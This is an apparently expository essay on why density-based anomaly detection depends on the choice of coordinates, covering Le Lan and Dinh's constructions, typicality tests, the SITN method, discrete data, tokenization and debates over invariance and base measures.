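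Proposition 2 shows that this isn't enough. Le Lan and Dinh consider a distribution in two or more dimensions with a positive density on a convex set. For any two points inside the set, not on its boundary, they construct a continuous, invertible map that swaps the points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Each point therefore ends up with the density the other had.

The idea is to do the swap somewhere that moving points around has no effect on the density. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map provides such a place, because it spreads the distribution evenly over a square. Within the square, draw a circle centred on the midpoint between the two points and passing through both. Half a turn about the midpoint swaps them. Turning the entire square would move its corners outside its old outline, so the rotation has to fade out before it reaches the edge. Let $r_0$ be the distance from the midpoint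 to either point, and let $r_{\max}$ be slightly larger. A point at distance $r$ from the midpoint turns through the angle

$$\theta(r) = \pi\, \frac{r_{\max} - r}{r_{\max} - r_0} \quad \text{for } r < r_{\max},$$

and points further out stay still. At $r = r_0$ the angle is $\pi$, which is half a turn, and at $r_{\max}$ it is zero. Points closer to the midpoint turn further, but this is just a convenient choice, and half a turn for all of them would work too.

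This twist preserves area because each thin ring around the midpoint rotates as a unit, and neighbouring rings only slide past each other. An even distribution therefore stays even. Applying the Knothe–Rosenblatt map in reverse then restores the original distribution, with the two points swapped.

Sometimes the circle doesn't fit inside the square, for example when the points lie near opposite corners. In that case, the proof first stretches the square at right angles to the line between the points. Both points are inside the square, so each has a small disc around it that is inside too. Because the square is convex, it also contains the strip between these discs. Stretching widens this strip until it contains the circle. The stretch is linear, so it multiplies all areas by the same factor and keeps the distribution even, and the proof can undo it after the twist. In more than two dimensions,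 the twist happens inside a ball, and each point moves parallel to one chosen plane.

For two sensors whose standard normal readings are independent, the pair (0, 0) has the highest possible density, about 0.159, and the pair (3, 0) has a density of about 0.0018. In the square, these pairs are at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9987, 0.5). A circle through both points just fits inside the square, and the twist moves only about a fifth of all normal pairs. Afterwards, the pair that was (3, 0) is at the peak of the bell curve and the pair that was (0, 0) is far out in the tail. A statistician given only a long list of the new pairs would find an ordinary bell curve.

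This map causes severe distortion. Because the outer point was very close to the edge, the rotation has to fade from half a turn to nothing within a ring about 0.001 wide, which separates points that used to be neighbours. Nobody would choose such coordinates for ordinary work, but the map does satisfy the condition that was supposed to prevent trouble. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that knowing the true density and fixing the shape of the distribution in advance still don't determine which individual points have low density. No rule could separate the two points if it used only the distribution and had to classify each point the same way in every coordinate system.

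One dimension allows much less freedom, because points on a line cannot go around each other. A continuous invertible map must be either always increasing or always decreasing. If it is increasing and leaves the distribution unchanged, the point with 10% of the probability below it must go to the point with 10% below it, and likewise for every other percentage, so nothing moves. If it is decreasing, the 10% point must go to the 90% point. The only map that moves anything is therefore the one that reflects the percentiles about the median.

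For the standard normal distribution, the reflection is $x \to -x$, which only swaps points of equal density. With a lopsided distribution, even the reflection can change which points are flagged. For the dust, it is $x \to \sqrt{1 - x^2}$. The new coordinate has the same density formula as the old one, $2x$, but a speck at 0.1 in the old coordinate is at 0.995 in the new one, so density scoring now flags specks at the edge of the disc instead of those at the centre.

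### A picture in which white is normal

All of these maps were constructed deliberately, but Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that uses the ordinary way of storing colours, as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 256. They generate 15,625 pixels at random and arrange them in a square image. Each pixel comes from one of three small cubes of colour and is equally likely to fall anywhere in its cube. All three numbers lie between 0 and 10 in the near-black cube, between 10 and 11 in the dark grey cube, and between 255 and 256 in the white cube.

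Dark grey pixels make up a share $\beta = 10^{-4}$ of the total, and white pixels make up a share $\alpha$ of the remainder. The article prints $\alpha = 1001^{-3}$, or about one in a billion, which must be a misprint. At that value the image would almost certainly contain no white pixels, and white would have by far the lowest density of the three. The argument depends on white and near-black having equal densities. The white cube has a volume of 1 and the near-black cube a volume of 1,000, so this requires

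$$\alpha(1-\beta) = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{1000}, \qquad \text{which gives } \alpha = \frac{1}{1001}.$$

This value also agrees with the final density of about $10^{-3}$ that the article reports.

| Colour | Share of pixels | Expected number | Volume of cube | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 99.89% | about 15,608 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| White | 0.10% | about 16 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.0001 |

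A person looking at the image sees a black square with about 16 white dots and would probably call the dots the anomalies. Density scoring, using the exact density, flags the one or two dark grey pixels, which are hard to see. One could defend this, since dark grey is the rarest of the three colours. The treatment of white is harder to defend, because white has the same density as near-black, so no threshold can flag the white dots without flagging the whole black background.

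People see a thousand tiny variations of black as one colour, but the stored numbers give each variation as much room as white. A scale that compressed the range 0 to 10 to a length of 1 for each of red, green and blue would correct this. The density of near-black would rise to almost 1 and white would stay at 0.001, so a threshold between the two would catch the white dots, along with the dark grey pixels. But the reason to prefer that scale comes from human eyesight, not from the density.

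Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to confuse a density model, but they argue that the coordinates of real data still depend on engineering choices made without anomalies in mind. Manufacturers tuned film and image sensors using the "Shirley card", a reference photograph of a white woman, and software may later compress the range of brightness or shrink the picture. Each of these steps affects how much space different images occupy, and some also discard information.

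### What the constructions require

Every one of these maps is built from $p$, so the propositions show that suitable coordinates exist for each distribution, but not how often an engineer would choose them by accident. The experiments with jet masses are better evidence about ordinary choices of coordinates, and in them the density model performed moderately worse. The propositions do rule out a guarantee based on the density alone, because it would have to hold in every coordinate system.

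Le Lan and Dinh warn that a bad actor could use Proposition 1 to manipulate a detector's results without altering the model. The attacker would need to control how the data are represented, but needing to know $p$ would be less of an obstacle, because they could use the trained model's estimate of it.

The maps also have to be invertible, and many real choices of features are not. appliedAI TransferLab gives the example of network intrusion detectors that use only a few statistics about each connection, which cannot identify it uniquely. The lost information may include whatever made the connection suspicious, but this is a separate problem from the one in the propositions. Even an invertible map can lose information on a computer. In double-precision arithmetic, the CDF of the bell curve rounds to exactly 1 for every reading above about 8.3, so readings of 9 and 900 become the same number.

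Finally, the density $p$ has to be positive everywhere. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse divides the density by a finite, positive factor, so a density of zero stays zero. A perfect density model would therefore flag points outside the support, the region where the distribution places probability, in every such coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh set this case aside because deep density models in practice spread some probability over the whole input space, and because adding even slight Gaussian noise to images makes their density positive everywhere.

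## Do typical sets or discrete data avoid the problem?

Density scoring treats the point of highest density as the most normal, but in many dimensions that can be a point nobody will observe. Some researchers therefore test whether an input resembles a typical draw from the distribution instead of whether its density is high. One could also object that changes of coordinates affect only continuous quantities, while computers store images and text as lists of whole numbers, each of which has a probability rather than a density.

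### The centre of a bell curve in 100 dimensions

Suppose a machine has 100 sensors whose readings are independent and standard normal. A full set of readings is a point in 100 dimensions. If $r$ is its distance from the centre (the square root of the sum of the squared readings), its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -50\log(2\pi) - \frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The log density is −91.9 at the centre and −141.9 at a distance of 10. The difference is 50 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the density is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times higher at the centre. But each squared reading averages 1, so $r^2$ averages 100 and $r$ is nearly always close to 10. About 84% of samples lie between 9 and 11 from the centre, and more than 99% lie between 8 and 12. The probability of a sample within 1 of the centre is about $2 \times 10^{-80}$.

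As in three dimensions, a thin shell contains more space the further it is from the centre. In 100 dimensions, its volume is proportional to $r^{99}$, which grows faster than the density falls until $r$ is almost 10. More generally, nearly all the probability of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lies in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre (the Gaussian annulus theorem).

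At a 5% false alarm rate, density scoring flags only points more than about 11.2 from the centre. If all 100 sensors got stuck at zero, their readings would get the best possible score.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test that would catch the jammed sensors. It uses the typical set, a concept from information theory. Let $H$ be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over normal data. A batch of $M$ inputs is typical if its own average is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $H$:

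$$\left|\, -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - H \,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The test flags any batch that is not typical. Unlike density scoring, it can flag inputs because their density is too high.

For the 100 sensors, the entropy is 141.9 nats, which exactly equals $-\log p$ at a distance of 10 from the centre. The left-hand side for a single set of readings is therefore $|r^2 - 100|/2$. If we choose $\varepsilon$ to give 5% false alarms, the test flags readings less than about 8.5 or more than about 11.3 from the centre. The jammed sensors have a deviation of 50, so they are well outside the typical set.

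With only one sensor, the test is no better than density scoring. The deviation is $|x^2 - 1|/2$, which is 0.5 for a reading of zero, the same as for an ordinary reading of 1.41. At a 5% false alarm rate, both methods flag the same readings and miss the jammed sensor. The test can catch the fault from 25 readings in a row, because their average deviation stays near 0.5, while a working sensor's exceeds 0.39 in only 1% of batches. But some uses require a verdict on a single input, such as a self-driving car's view of the road.

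Nalisnick and colleagues apply the test to a single image on the reasoning that its thousands of pixel values can serve the same purpose as a batch. Their argument assumes that the log-density is a sum of separate terms, one per dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so how tightly the log-densities of real images cluster around their average has to be measured.

Nobody can calculate the entropy of a large image model exactly, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it by averaging $-\log p$ over the training images. They then drew many random batches of normal images that the model had not seen in training and set $\varepsilon$ so that about 99% of these batches would pass. On their earlier problem of telling house numbers from animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, and falsely flagged about 1% of normal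 batches.

The test failed on other datasets. A PixelCNN model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same range of densities as pictures of clothing. Even with batches of 25, the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, compared with 5% of the clothing batches. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave photographs of animals and vehicles log-densities closer to the average than those it gave new pictures of faces. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the densities of these models are fundamentally limited for detecting anomalies.

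### Typicality in other coordinates

The typicality test can fail even with a perfect model, because typicality depends on the density, which depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that all their constructions affect the test. In coordinates that make every density equal to 1, the log-density and the entropy are both zero, so the deviation is zero for every possible batch and the test never flags anything.

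They also used the construction that gives a chosen ball of normal points a density of 0.1 and everything else a density of 1. If the ball contains 5% of the probability, the entropy is $0.05 \times \log 10$, or 0.115. Points outside the ball then have a deviation of 0.115, and points inside it have a deviation of 2.19. The typicality test, like density scoring, can therefore be set to flag exactly the normal points in the ball.

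The map that swaps two points without changing the distribution also leaves the entropy unchanged. For the 100 sensors, it can swap the centre with an ordinary point at distance 10. In the new coordinates, the all-zero readings pass the typical-set test and the readings at that ordinary point fail it.

These maps are contrived, but appliedAI TransferLab disputes that the centre is anomalous even without them. A region around the centre is more probable than any region of equal volume inside the shell, by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ for a ball of radius 1. The centre seems strange because we compare points by their distance from it. If we record only that distance, $r$, its density is proportional to $r^{99}e^{-r^2/2}$, which is zero at the centre and peaks near 10. Ordinary density scoring on $r$ would therefore flag the centre without using typical sets. But $r$ discards the point's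 direction, so it is not an equivalent coordinate, and somebody has to decide that distance is the feature that matters.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this choice with the average of the coordinates. For 100 working sensors, the average reading is usually within 0.2 of zero. The centre's average is exactly zero, so by this measure it is as ordinary as possible. A set of readings that all equal 1 is exactly 10 from the centre, so it passes the typicality test perfectly, but its average is ten standard deviations above zero.

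Li and colleagues overstate their case when they describe points on the sphere in general as atypical by their average, because most points at distance 10 have an average close to zero. But their main point is still right that judgements of typicality depend on how one groups the possible inputs, which they call coarse-graining. The centre is anomalous when inputs are grouped by distance but normal when they are grouped by average. The entropy-based definition gives a reason to group by distance here, since distance determines the density, but as they note, that density depends on how one represents the data.

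### A hundred flips of a biased coin

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to typical sets even when nobody changes the coordinates. Their example is a long series of independent flips with a 75% chance of a one and a 25% chance of a zero. With 100 flips, the single most probable sequence is all ones. Compared with any particular sequence of 75 ones and 25 zeros, it replaces 25 factors of ¼ with ¾, so it is

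$$3^{25} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{11}$$

times more probable. The typical set nevertheless excludes it, because typical sequences have close to 75 ones. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ sequences with exactly 75 ones, and their combined probability is 9%, while the probability of all ones is about $3 \times 10^{-13}$.

The usual argument for the typical set is that it contains nearly all the probability in a relatively small number of sequences. Zhang and colleagues show that other sets do this slightly better. For example, replacing the sequence of 75 ones followed by 25 zeros with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. The all-ones sequence then counts as normal and the removed sequence counts as an anomaly. This seems arbitrary, but the original set is no better in size or probability.

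Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability, although its size is of the same order. Density scoring does select the smallest such set in its chosen coordinates. The typical set is distinctive because its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why an anomaly detector should need this.

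The all-ones sequence still looks suspicious, and *typicality addendum* (2020) attributes this kind of intuition to ignoring the order of the flips. If we record only the number of ones, there are 101 possible outcomes, and a count of 100 is among the rare ones. If we record the order, the all-ones sequence is the most probable outcome. Counting the ones makes sense if we suspect that someone has substituted a coin that always shows ones. If we suspect that someone is faking the flips by writing all the ones first, the order matters, and 75 ones followed by 25 zeros should look suspicious.

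### Checking whether the noise looks random

SITN, a newer method from *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), examines much more than distance or density. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, a flow-based model that applies its invertible map gradually, to turn an image of 3,072 numbers into a "noise vector" of the same length. If the model is perfect, the vectors for normal images follow the standard normal distribution, so the entries of each vector should look like independent draws from a bell curve.

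SITN checks this with two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the vector's sorted entries with the values expected from a bell curve. The other measures how uneven the vector's power spectrum is, which reveals repeating patterns. SITN converts each statistic to a percentile based on normal images and uses the higher one as the anomaly score.

| Normal images | Anomalies | AUROC, density scoring | AUROC, typicality test | AUROC, SITN |
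|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | Faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces | Animals and vehicles | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

These are good results for a method that judges one image at a time and never sees an anomaly in training. Bomatter and colleagues also tested images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and compression. SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality. Its most obvious mistakes involved large plain backgrounds, which left visible patches in the noise even when the image was normal. The researchers suspect the neural network's design causes this.

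Bomatter and colleagues start from the fact that the noise vectors follow the standard normal distribution if and only if the images follow the nominal distribution. This holds for whole distributions, but it does not determine whether a single image is anomalous. Images of an unfamiliar kind could map to a tiny group of noise vectors that all look ordinary. That group would have very low probability, but so would any other group of vectors that is small enough.

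A perfect density model does not determine which noise vector an image maps to, either. Rotating the noise space leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged, so a perfect flow followed by a rotation is still perfect and gives every image the same density. But a suitable rotation can turn any vector into any other of the same length. It could turn a vector with an obvious checkerboard pattern into one that looks like ordinary noise, and SITN would then pass the image it had flagged.

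The training method does favour one map, and the results suggest that this map often leaves traces of unfamiliar images in the noise. SITN therefore depends on the starting coordinates, the training method and the network to produce useful traces, and on its two statistics to detect them. It can guarantee a false alarm rate using only normal images, but it can't guarantee that it will detect a given kind of anomaly.

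### Relabelling and regrouping discrete data

For discrete data, the most direct objection from coordinates disappears. If $X$ has a countable list of possible values and $f$ gives each one a different new label, then

$$P(f(X) = f(x)) = P(X = x).$$

For discrete data, the change-of-variables formula has no Jacobian determinant because relabelling outcomes doesn't stretch or compress any volume. A die shows six with probability 1/6 whether we record the result as 6 or as 36. Once we fix the list of outcomes, relabelling can't change which are the least probable. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not directly apply here, but they argue that a similar dependence on representation arises when we choose which outcomes to count as the same.

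Suppose we record how far each speck of dust on the disc is from the centre, taking the radius as 1 and rounding down to a tenth. The innermost interval contains 1% of the specks and the outermost contains 19%, so the least probable outcome is at the centre. If we round the fourth power of the distance in the same way, the innermost interval contains 32% and the outermost contains 5%, so the least probable outcome is at the edge. Both records are discrete and we know their probabilities exactly, but the choice of coordinate determines where the boundaries between intervals fall.

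Much the same happens with the picture of near-black, white and dark grey pixels. Suppose the file stores red, green and blue in steps of 1. The near-black pixels are spread over 1,000 outcomes, each as probable as the single white one, so the original difficulty remains. If the file uses steps of 10, all the near-black shades become one outcome with a probability of 99.89%, while white stays at 0.10% and dark grey at 0.01%. A threshold of 1% then flags both the white and the dark grey pixels.

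Li and colleagues give a more familiar example, a collection of animals with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and each breed is as common as the others of its species, a particular dog breed has a probability of 0.05% and a particular cat breed has a probability of 5%. A detector that works with breeds would rate every dog as 100 times less probable than every cat. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to find animals other than dogs and cats, and Li and colleagues recommend modelling only the two species. Grouping can also create a difference in probability. If all 1,010 breeds are equally common, every breed has the same probability, but cats as a group make up only about 1% of the animals.

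Dividing outcomes finely enough can produce almost any ranking. Suppose outcome A has a probability of 90% and outcome B has a probability of 10%. If A comes in 18 equally common varieties and we record which one occurred, each variety has a probability of 5%, half that of B. Dividing an outcome into $k$ equally common varieties divides its probability by $k$, much as stretching space lowers a density. Choosing a different $k$ for each outcome can therefore approximate the arbitrary densities of the continuous case.

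This result is weaker than the one for continuous data, because a list of breeds contains more information than a list of species, whereas two equivalent sets of coordinates contain the same information. Someone could therefore insist on using the most detailed record available, and relabelling that record would never change the verdict. But the most detailed record often depends on engineering decisions, such as how many shades a camera stores. It can also be wrong for the purpose. When dogs and cats are equally common, the more detailed list makes every dog look strange. Even with a fixed list, the improbable outcomes aren't necessarily the anomalies, as the all-ones sequence showed.

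Le Lan and Dinh see methods based on the probabilities of groups as compatible with their argument, because anyone who uses these methods must deliberately choose the groups. For example, a breeder might want an alert for a rare breed, while a veterinary clinic might want one only for a species it does not treat.

### Tokens

Language models work with tokens, short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. *shorter tokens are more likely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the choice of tokens can matter even when it doesn't change the probability of any complete outcome. Suppose Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn are equally likely to speak next. If each name is one token, each token has a probability of 20%. If the first letter is a separate token, A has a probability of 20%, while B and C have 40% each. Each complete name still has a probability of 20%, but a rule that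 keeps only the two most probable first tokens now excludes Alice.

In anomaly detection, the problem can arise with averages as well as thresholds. A tokenizer might keep "Alice" whole but split the other four names after the first letter. All five names are equally probable, so each has a total $-\log P$ of 1.61. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 1.61 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob, which makes Alice look twice as surprising per token.

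Such averages also define a typical set for text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Bell, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2024) proves that in any long text a language model generates, the average of $-\log P$ per token approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions for each token. A long text in which these two averages are not close is therefore very unlikely to have come from that model by ordinary sampling. However, a text in which they are close did not necessarily come from the model, and both averages depend on how the tokenizer divides the text.

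An experiment in the LessWrong post shows that these effects can be large in practice. It compared two small language models trained with different tokenizers, one of which always made an initial "c" a separate token. When the models sampled from their full probabilities, the tokenizer made little difference to how often words began with each letter. With two common settings, one that considers only the 200 most probable tokens and one that favours probable tokens further, the share of words beginning with "c" rose from 4% to 10%. The experiment didn't test anomaly detection, but a detector that applies a threshold to individual tokens would depend on the tokenizer for the same reason.

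## Should the verdict be the same in every coordinate system?

If one engineer records sound power in watts and another records the same sounds in decibels, they have the same information, but density scoring can give them different anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh regard this as a defect. They propose the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates $f$. If a method flags the set $A$ when the data are written as $x$, it should flag $f(A)$, which contains the same objects, when the data are written as $f(x)$.

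The condition about unlimited data is needed because good features help a network learn from a limited number of examples. Le Lan and Dinh accept this but argue that the advantage should fade as the amount of data grows.

### The argument from classification

Their case rests on a comparison with ordinary classification. Engineers have trained image classifiers on pixels, on JPEG data, on the internal features of other networks and even on encrypted pictures. They keep the same labels each time, because a picture of a cat shows a cat in every format. If $c^*$ is the perfect classifier for $x$, then the perfect classifier for $f(x)$ first undoes the map and then applies $c^*$:

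$$(c^* \circ f^{-1})(f(x)) = c^*(x).$$

Suppose a point in space belongs to class 1 when the squares of its coordinates add up to more than 1. If we instead describe each point by its distance $r$ from the centre and two angles, the rule becomes $r > 1$, which puts every point in the same class as before. With enough data, a good learning algorithm should find the correct rule in either system. Le Lan and Dinh call this a fundamental, though weak, requirement. They argue that anomaly detection should meet it too, since it also sorts objects into two classes.

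The comparison leaves out the labels, however. Suppose someone labels the specks of dust within 0.5 of the disc's centre "inner" and the rest "outer". In the fourth-power coordinate the boundary is at 0.0625, and a classifier can find it there just as well, because it has labelled specks from both sides. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels. So one can agree that whether an object is an anomaly doesn't depend on how we describe it, and still doubt that a method without labels could give the same verdict under every description.

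### The objection from ranks

The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper. In the appliedAI TransferLab commentary on the paper, *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, Abu Zaid (2022) reports that the reviewers welcomed the challenge to current practice but did not accept the principle. He gives the year as 2020, but it was probably the 2021 conference, whose review scores were already public in November 2020, according to *ICLR2021 OpenReviewData*. A workshop on flow-based models later invited Le Lan to speak about the argument, in a talk called *On the use of density models for anomaly detection*.

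The NeurIPS workshop talk made Abu Zaid rethink the basic setup of anomaly detection, but he ended up agreeing with the reviewers. His main argument is a story about scientists who have discovered a particle whose state is a number between 0 and 1. They know that the states are evenly distributed, except in one of $n$ equal intervals, where the density is half what it is elsewhere. They want to find this sparse interval.

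Unfortunately, they can't measure a state. They can only compare two particles and see which has the higher one. So they compare each particle with a great many others and record the fraction that have lower states. This fraction is the CDF of the state, and it follows a uniform distribution wherever the sparse interval is. If $D$ is their data and $i$ is the number of the sparse interval, Bayes' rule gives

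$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid i)\,P(i)}{P(D)} = P(i),$$

because $D$ is equally probable for every $i$. The scientists end up believing exactly what they believed before the experiment.

No detector could succeed here, because the information is gone. The principle becomes a problem when the scientists buy a better instrument and measure the states directly. Abu Zaid simulated this for five intervals, and an ordinary density estimate clearly showed the dip in each case. But a continuous, invertible map links each state to its rank, so a method that obeys the principle must flag the same particles it would have flagged from the ranks and gains nothing from the better instrument.

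### How badly an invariant method must do

Abu Zaid quantifies this failure with ten intervals. The density is about 1.05 in nine of them and 0.53 in the sparse one, which holds 1/19 of the particles, or 5.3%. Those particles have ranks from 0 to 1/19 if the sparse interval is the first, from 2/19 to 3/19 if it is the second, and so on up to 18/19 to 1 if it is the tenth, so the ranges do not overlap.

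An invariant method has to choose one set of ranks, $O$, and flag it in all ten cases. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of $O$ that lies in the range belonging to interval $i$. Converting ranks back into states stretches that range twice as much as the others when interval $i$ is the sparse one, because the density there is half as high. The share of the flagged region that really lies in the sparse interval is therefore

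$$\frac{2a_i}{1 + a_i} \le 2a_i.$$

The ranges don't overlap, so the fractions $a_i$ add up to at most 1. The share averaged over all $n$ cases is at most $2/n$, so it is at most $2/n$ in at least one case. With ten intervals, the bound is 20%. A region chosen without looking at the data would score 10% on average, so an invariant method can do at most about twice as well as chance.

For instance, a method that flags the lowest 5.3% of ranks would be exactly right if the first interval were the sparse one and completely wrong in the other nine cases. Density scoring on the measured states, with the threshold set between the two densities, would be exactly right in all ten.

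This comparison favours density scoring by design, because Abu Zaid defines the anomalies as the states with low density on the original scale. The scientists also knew from the start that the density should be even on that scale and no other. Le Lan and Dinh could reply that this is the kind of assumption they want people to state. Still, the example shows that a method cannot use such knowledge if it must treat every scale alike.

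### Percentiles chosen in advance

The same reasoning applies to any method that learns only from normal data. Abu Zaid assumes that the method is deterministic and that, as the data grow, its result converges to one that depends only on their distribution. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map turns every suitable distribution into the uniform distribution on a cube. If the method flags a set $O$ for the uniform distribution, then for every other suitable distribution the principle requires it to flag the set that the map sends to $O$.

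For a single measurement, $O$ is a list of percentiles, and somebody has to choose it before seeing any data. The data only determine which readings fall at those percentiles. Abu Zaid comments that the result then has "almost nothing to do with the problem at hand".

The choice is narrower still, because recording $-x$ instead of $x$ turns the 10th percentile into the 90th, so a rule that flags one must flag the other. Flagging the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5% is allowed, and so is flagging the middle 5%, but flagging only the top 5% is not. The two-tailed rule is sensible for many measurements, but it would be a poor choice for a machine whose readings are normally close to either 0 or 10, because it would not flag a reading of 5.

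### With two measurements, all or nothing

In two or more dimensions, even this limited choice disappears. This follows from Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 2, though they do not state it.

Let $R(P)$ be the set of points that a rule flags when the nominal distribution is $P$, and suppose that the rule uses nothing but $P$. Write $f(P)$ for the distribution of the data in the new coordinates. The principle requires

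$$R(f(P)) = f(R(P)).$$

Now pick any two points $a$ and $b$ inside the region where the data lie. Proposition 2 supplies a continuous, invertible map $f$ that swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged, so $f(P) = P$. The rule receives the same distribution before and after the map, so it must flag the same set, and the equation becomes

$$R(P) = f(R(P)).$$

If the rule flags $a$, then $a$ is in $R(P)$, so $b = f(a)$ is in $f(R(P))$. This set equals $R(P)$, so the rule also flags $b$. Since $a$ and $b$ could be any two interior points, the rule must flag all interior points or none.

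The points on the boundary of the region together have zero probability, so they can't change the rule's false alarm rate, which is either 0% or 100%. No threshold can produce the usual 5%. A detector that gives scores instead of verdicts has to give every interior point the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. One that uses random numbers has to flag every point with the same probability, so it does no better than guessing.

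The argument doesn't rely on density, so it also applies to autoencoders, nearest-neighbour methods and typicality tests, as long as their results with unlimited data depend only on the nominal distribution. Like density scoring, every other detector of this kind that beats guessing on anomalies inside the region breaks the principle, so it would be unfair to count this against density scoring in particular.

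Anyone who wants a useful detector must therefore either drop full invariance and justify one coordinate system, or keep invariance and supply something besides the nominal distribution, such as a second distribution to compare it with.

### Renaming points and moving them

In Bayesian statistics, highest-density regions depend on the coordinates, and so does the single most probable value of an unknown quantity. Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*, starts from the idea that two people with the same knowledge should draw the same conclusions, and gives an example where they don't. In $x$ and $y$ coordinates, a two-dimensional bell curve has a density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$, which peaks at the center. If the same points are described by their angle and their distance $r$ from the center, the density is proportional to $r e^{-r^2}$, which has no peak there.

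According to Jermyn, the two people have unknowingly asked different questions. Each has found the tiny cell of space most likely to contain the true value, but their coordinates divide space into different cells.

Mathematicians call the notion of volume behind a density its base measure. When people change coordinates, they usually switch to the ordinary volume of the new coordinates without saying so. They could instead keep the old volume. In the example, a small area $dx\,dy$ equals $r\,dr\,d\theta$, so dividing the probability by $r\,dr\,d\theta$ rather than $dr\,d\theta$ gives $e^{-r^2}$ again, and the peak returns to the centre.

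This lets Jermyn separate two requirements that are easy to confuse. Let $R(P, \mu)$ be the set that a rule flags, given a distribution $P$ and a base measure $\mu$. Coordinate invariance means that the verdict stays the same when both are translated into the new coordinates:

$$R(f(P), f(\mu)) = f(R(P, \mu)).$$

Jermyn considers it essential that the verdict be the same in every coordinate system, because otherwise the problem is not well defined. Density scoring easily meets this requirement. In the fourth-power coordinate, a speck of dust at distance 0.1 had a density of 50. One unit of that coordinate corresponds to 250 units of distance at this point, so dividing by 250 gives back the original density of 0.2.

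The other requirement is invariance under diffeomorphisms, which are smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses. Here the map moves the distribution but the base measure stays where it was:

$$R(f(P), \mu) = f(R(P, \mu)).$$

Jermyn calls this a substantive restriction because such a map rearranges the points of the space rather than just renaming them. Le Lan and Dinh's principle amounts to this stronger demand when the method receives only a list of numbers and measures volume in whatever coordinates they come in. The swap between two points shows the difference, since it preserves the distribution but changes ordinary volume, so a rule that uses a base measure can distinguish the points.

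Converting the volume along with the density makes the verdict the same in every coordinate system, but the verdict can still be wrong because it depends on the base measure. If the base measure is length along the radius, the dust specks near the centre are anomalous, whereas if it is area on the disc, none are. Area seems the better choice, but only because we know that dust falls on surfaces.

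### Where a base measure could come from

Jermyn recommends choosing a metric, which defines the distance between neighbouring points, and deriving the volume from it. Volume alone constrains shape very little. Stirring oil into water can stretch a drop into long threads without changing its volume, and the twist that swaps two points in the uniform square distorts neighbourhoods similarly. Many anomaly detectors need distances anyway, and Abu Zaid argues that most notions of an anomaly depend on a metric, if only implicitly.

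For an unknown parameter, Jermyn gets the metric from the statistical model, in much the same way as the remedy for highest-density regions. Suppose we want the variance of a bell curve with mean zero, and the squares of ten measurements add up to 10. With a common prior, the usual method, which takes the densest point, estimates the variance as 0.91 if we work with the standard deviation and 0.83 if we work with the variance. Jermyn's method gives 1 in both cases.

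Without such a model, Jermyn sees no good way to choose a metric, and finds this unsurprising. The designer of a detector trained on normal data usually has to get the metric or the base measure from somewhere else.

### Requiring less invariance

One possible source is knowledge about which changes don't matter. In the blog post *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations*, Justin Tan suggests that the principle may be too strong for useful methods and proposes a weaker version. If we know the symmetries of a problem, we can require the model to respect those and no others:

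$$p(g \cdot x) = p(x) \quad \text{for every symmetry } g.$$

Tan's example is a system of many particles. Rotating or shifting the whole system does not change anything physical, so a detector should not flag it in one orientation and pass it in another. Researchers have built generative models with such symmetries for problems in particle physics. He isn't sure that this approach would work better than using the largest generative model available.

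The effect of building in the symmetry depends on the data. If the normal systems already come in every orientation equally often, a perfect density model has the symmetry anyway, and building it in only reduces estimation error. If they nearly all happen to face the same way, building it in makes the detector ignore their shared orientation, which it could not have learned to do from the data.

But symmetries rarely determine the choice of coordinates completely. Once we ignore the position and orientation of a pair of particles, only the distance $d$ between them remains. One physicist might record $d$ and another $1/d$, which is proportional to the electrical energy of two charges. Moving or rotating the pair changes neither number. But the density of $1/d$ is $d^2$ times the density of $d$, so the physicists can still disagree about which pairs are anomalous.

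### Common ground

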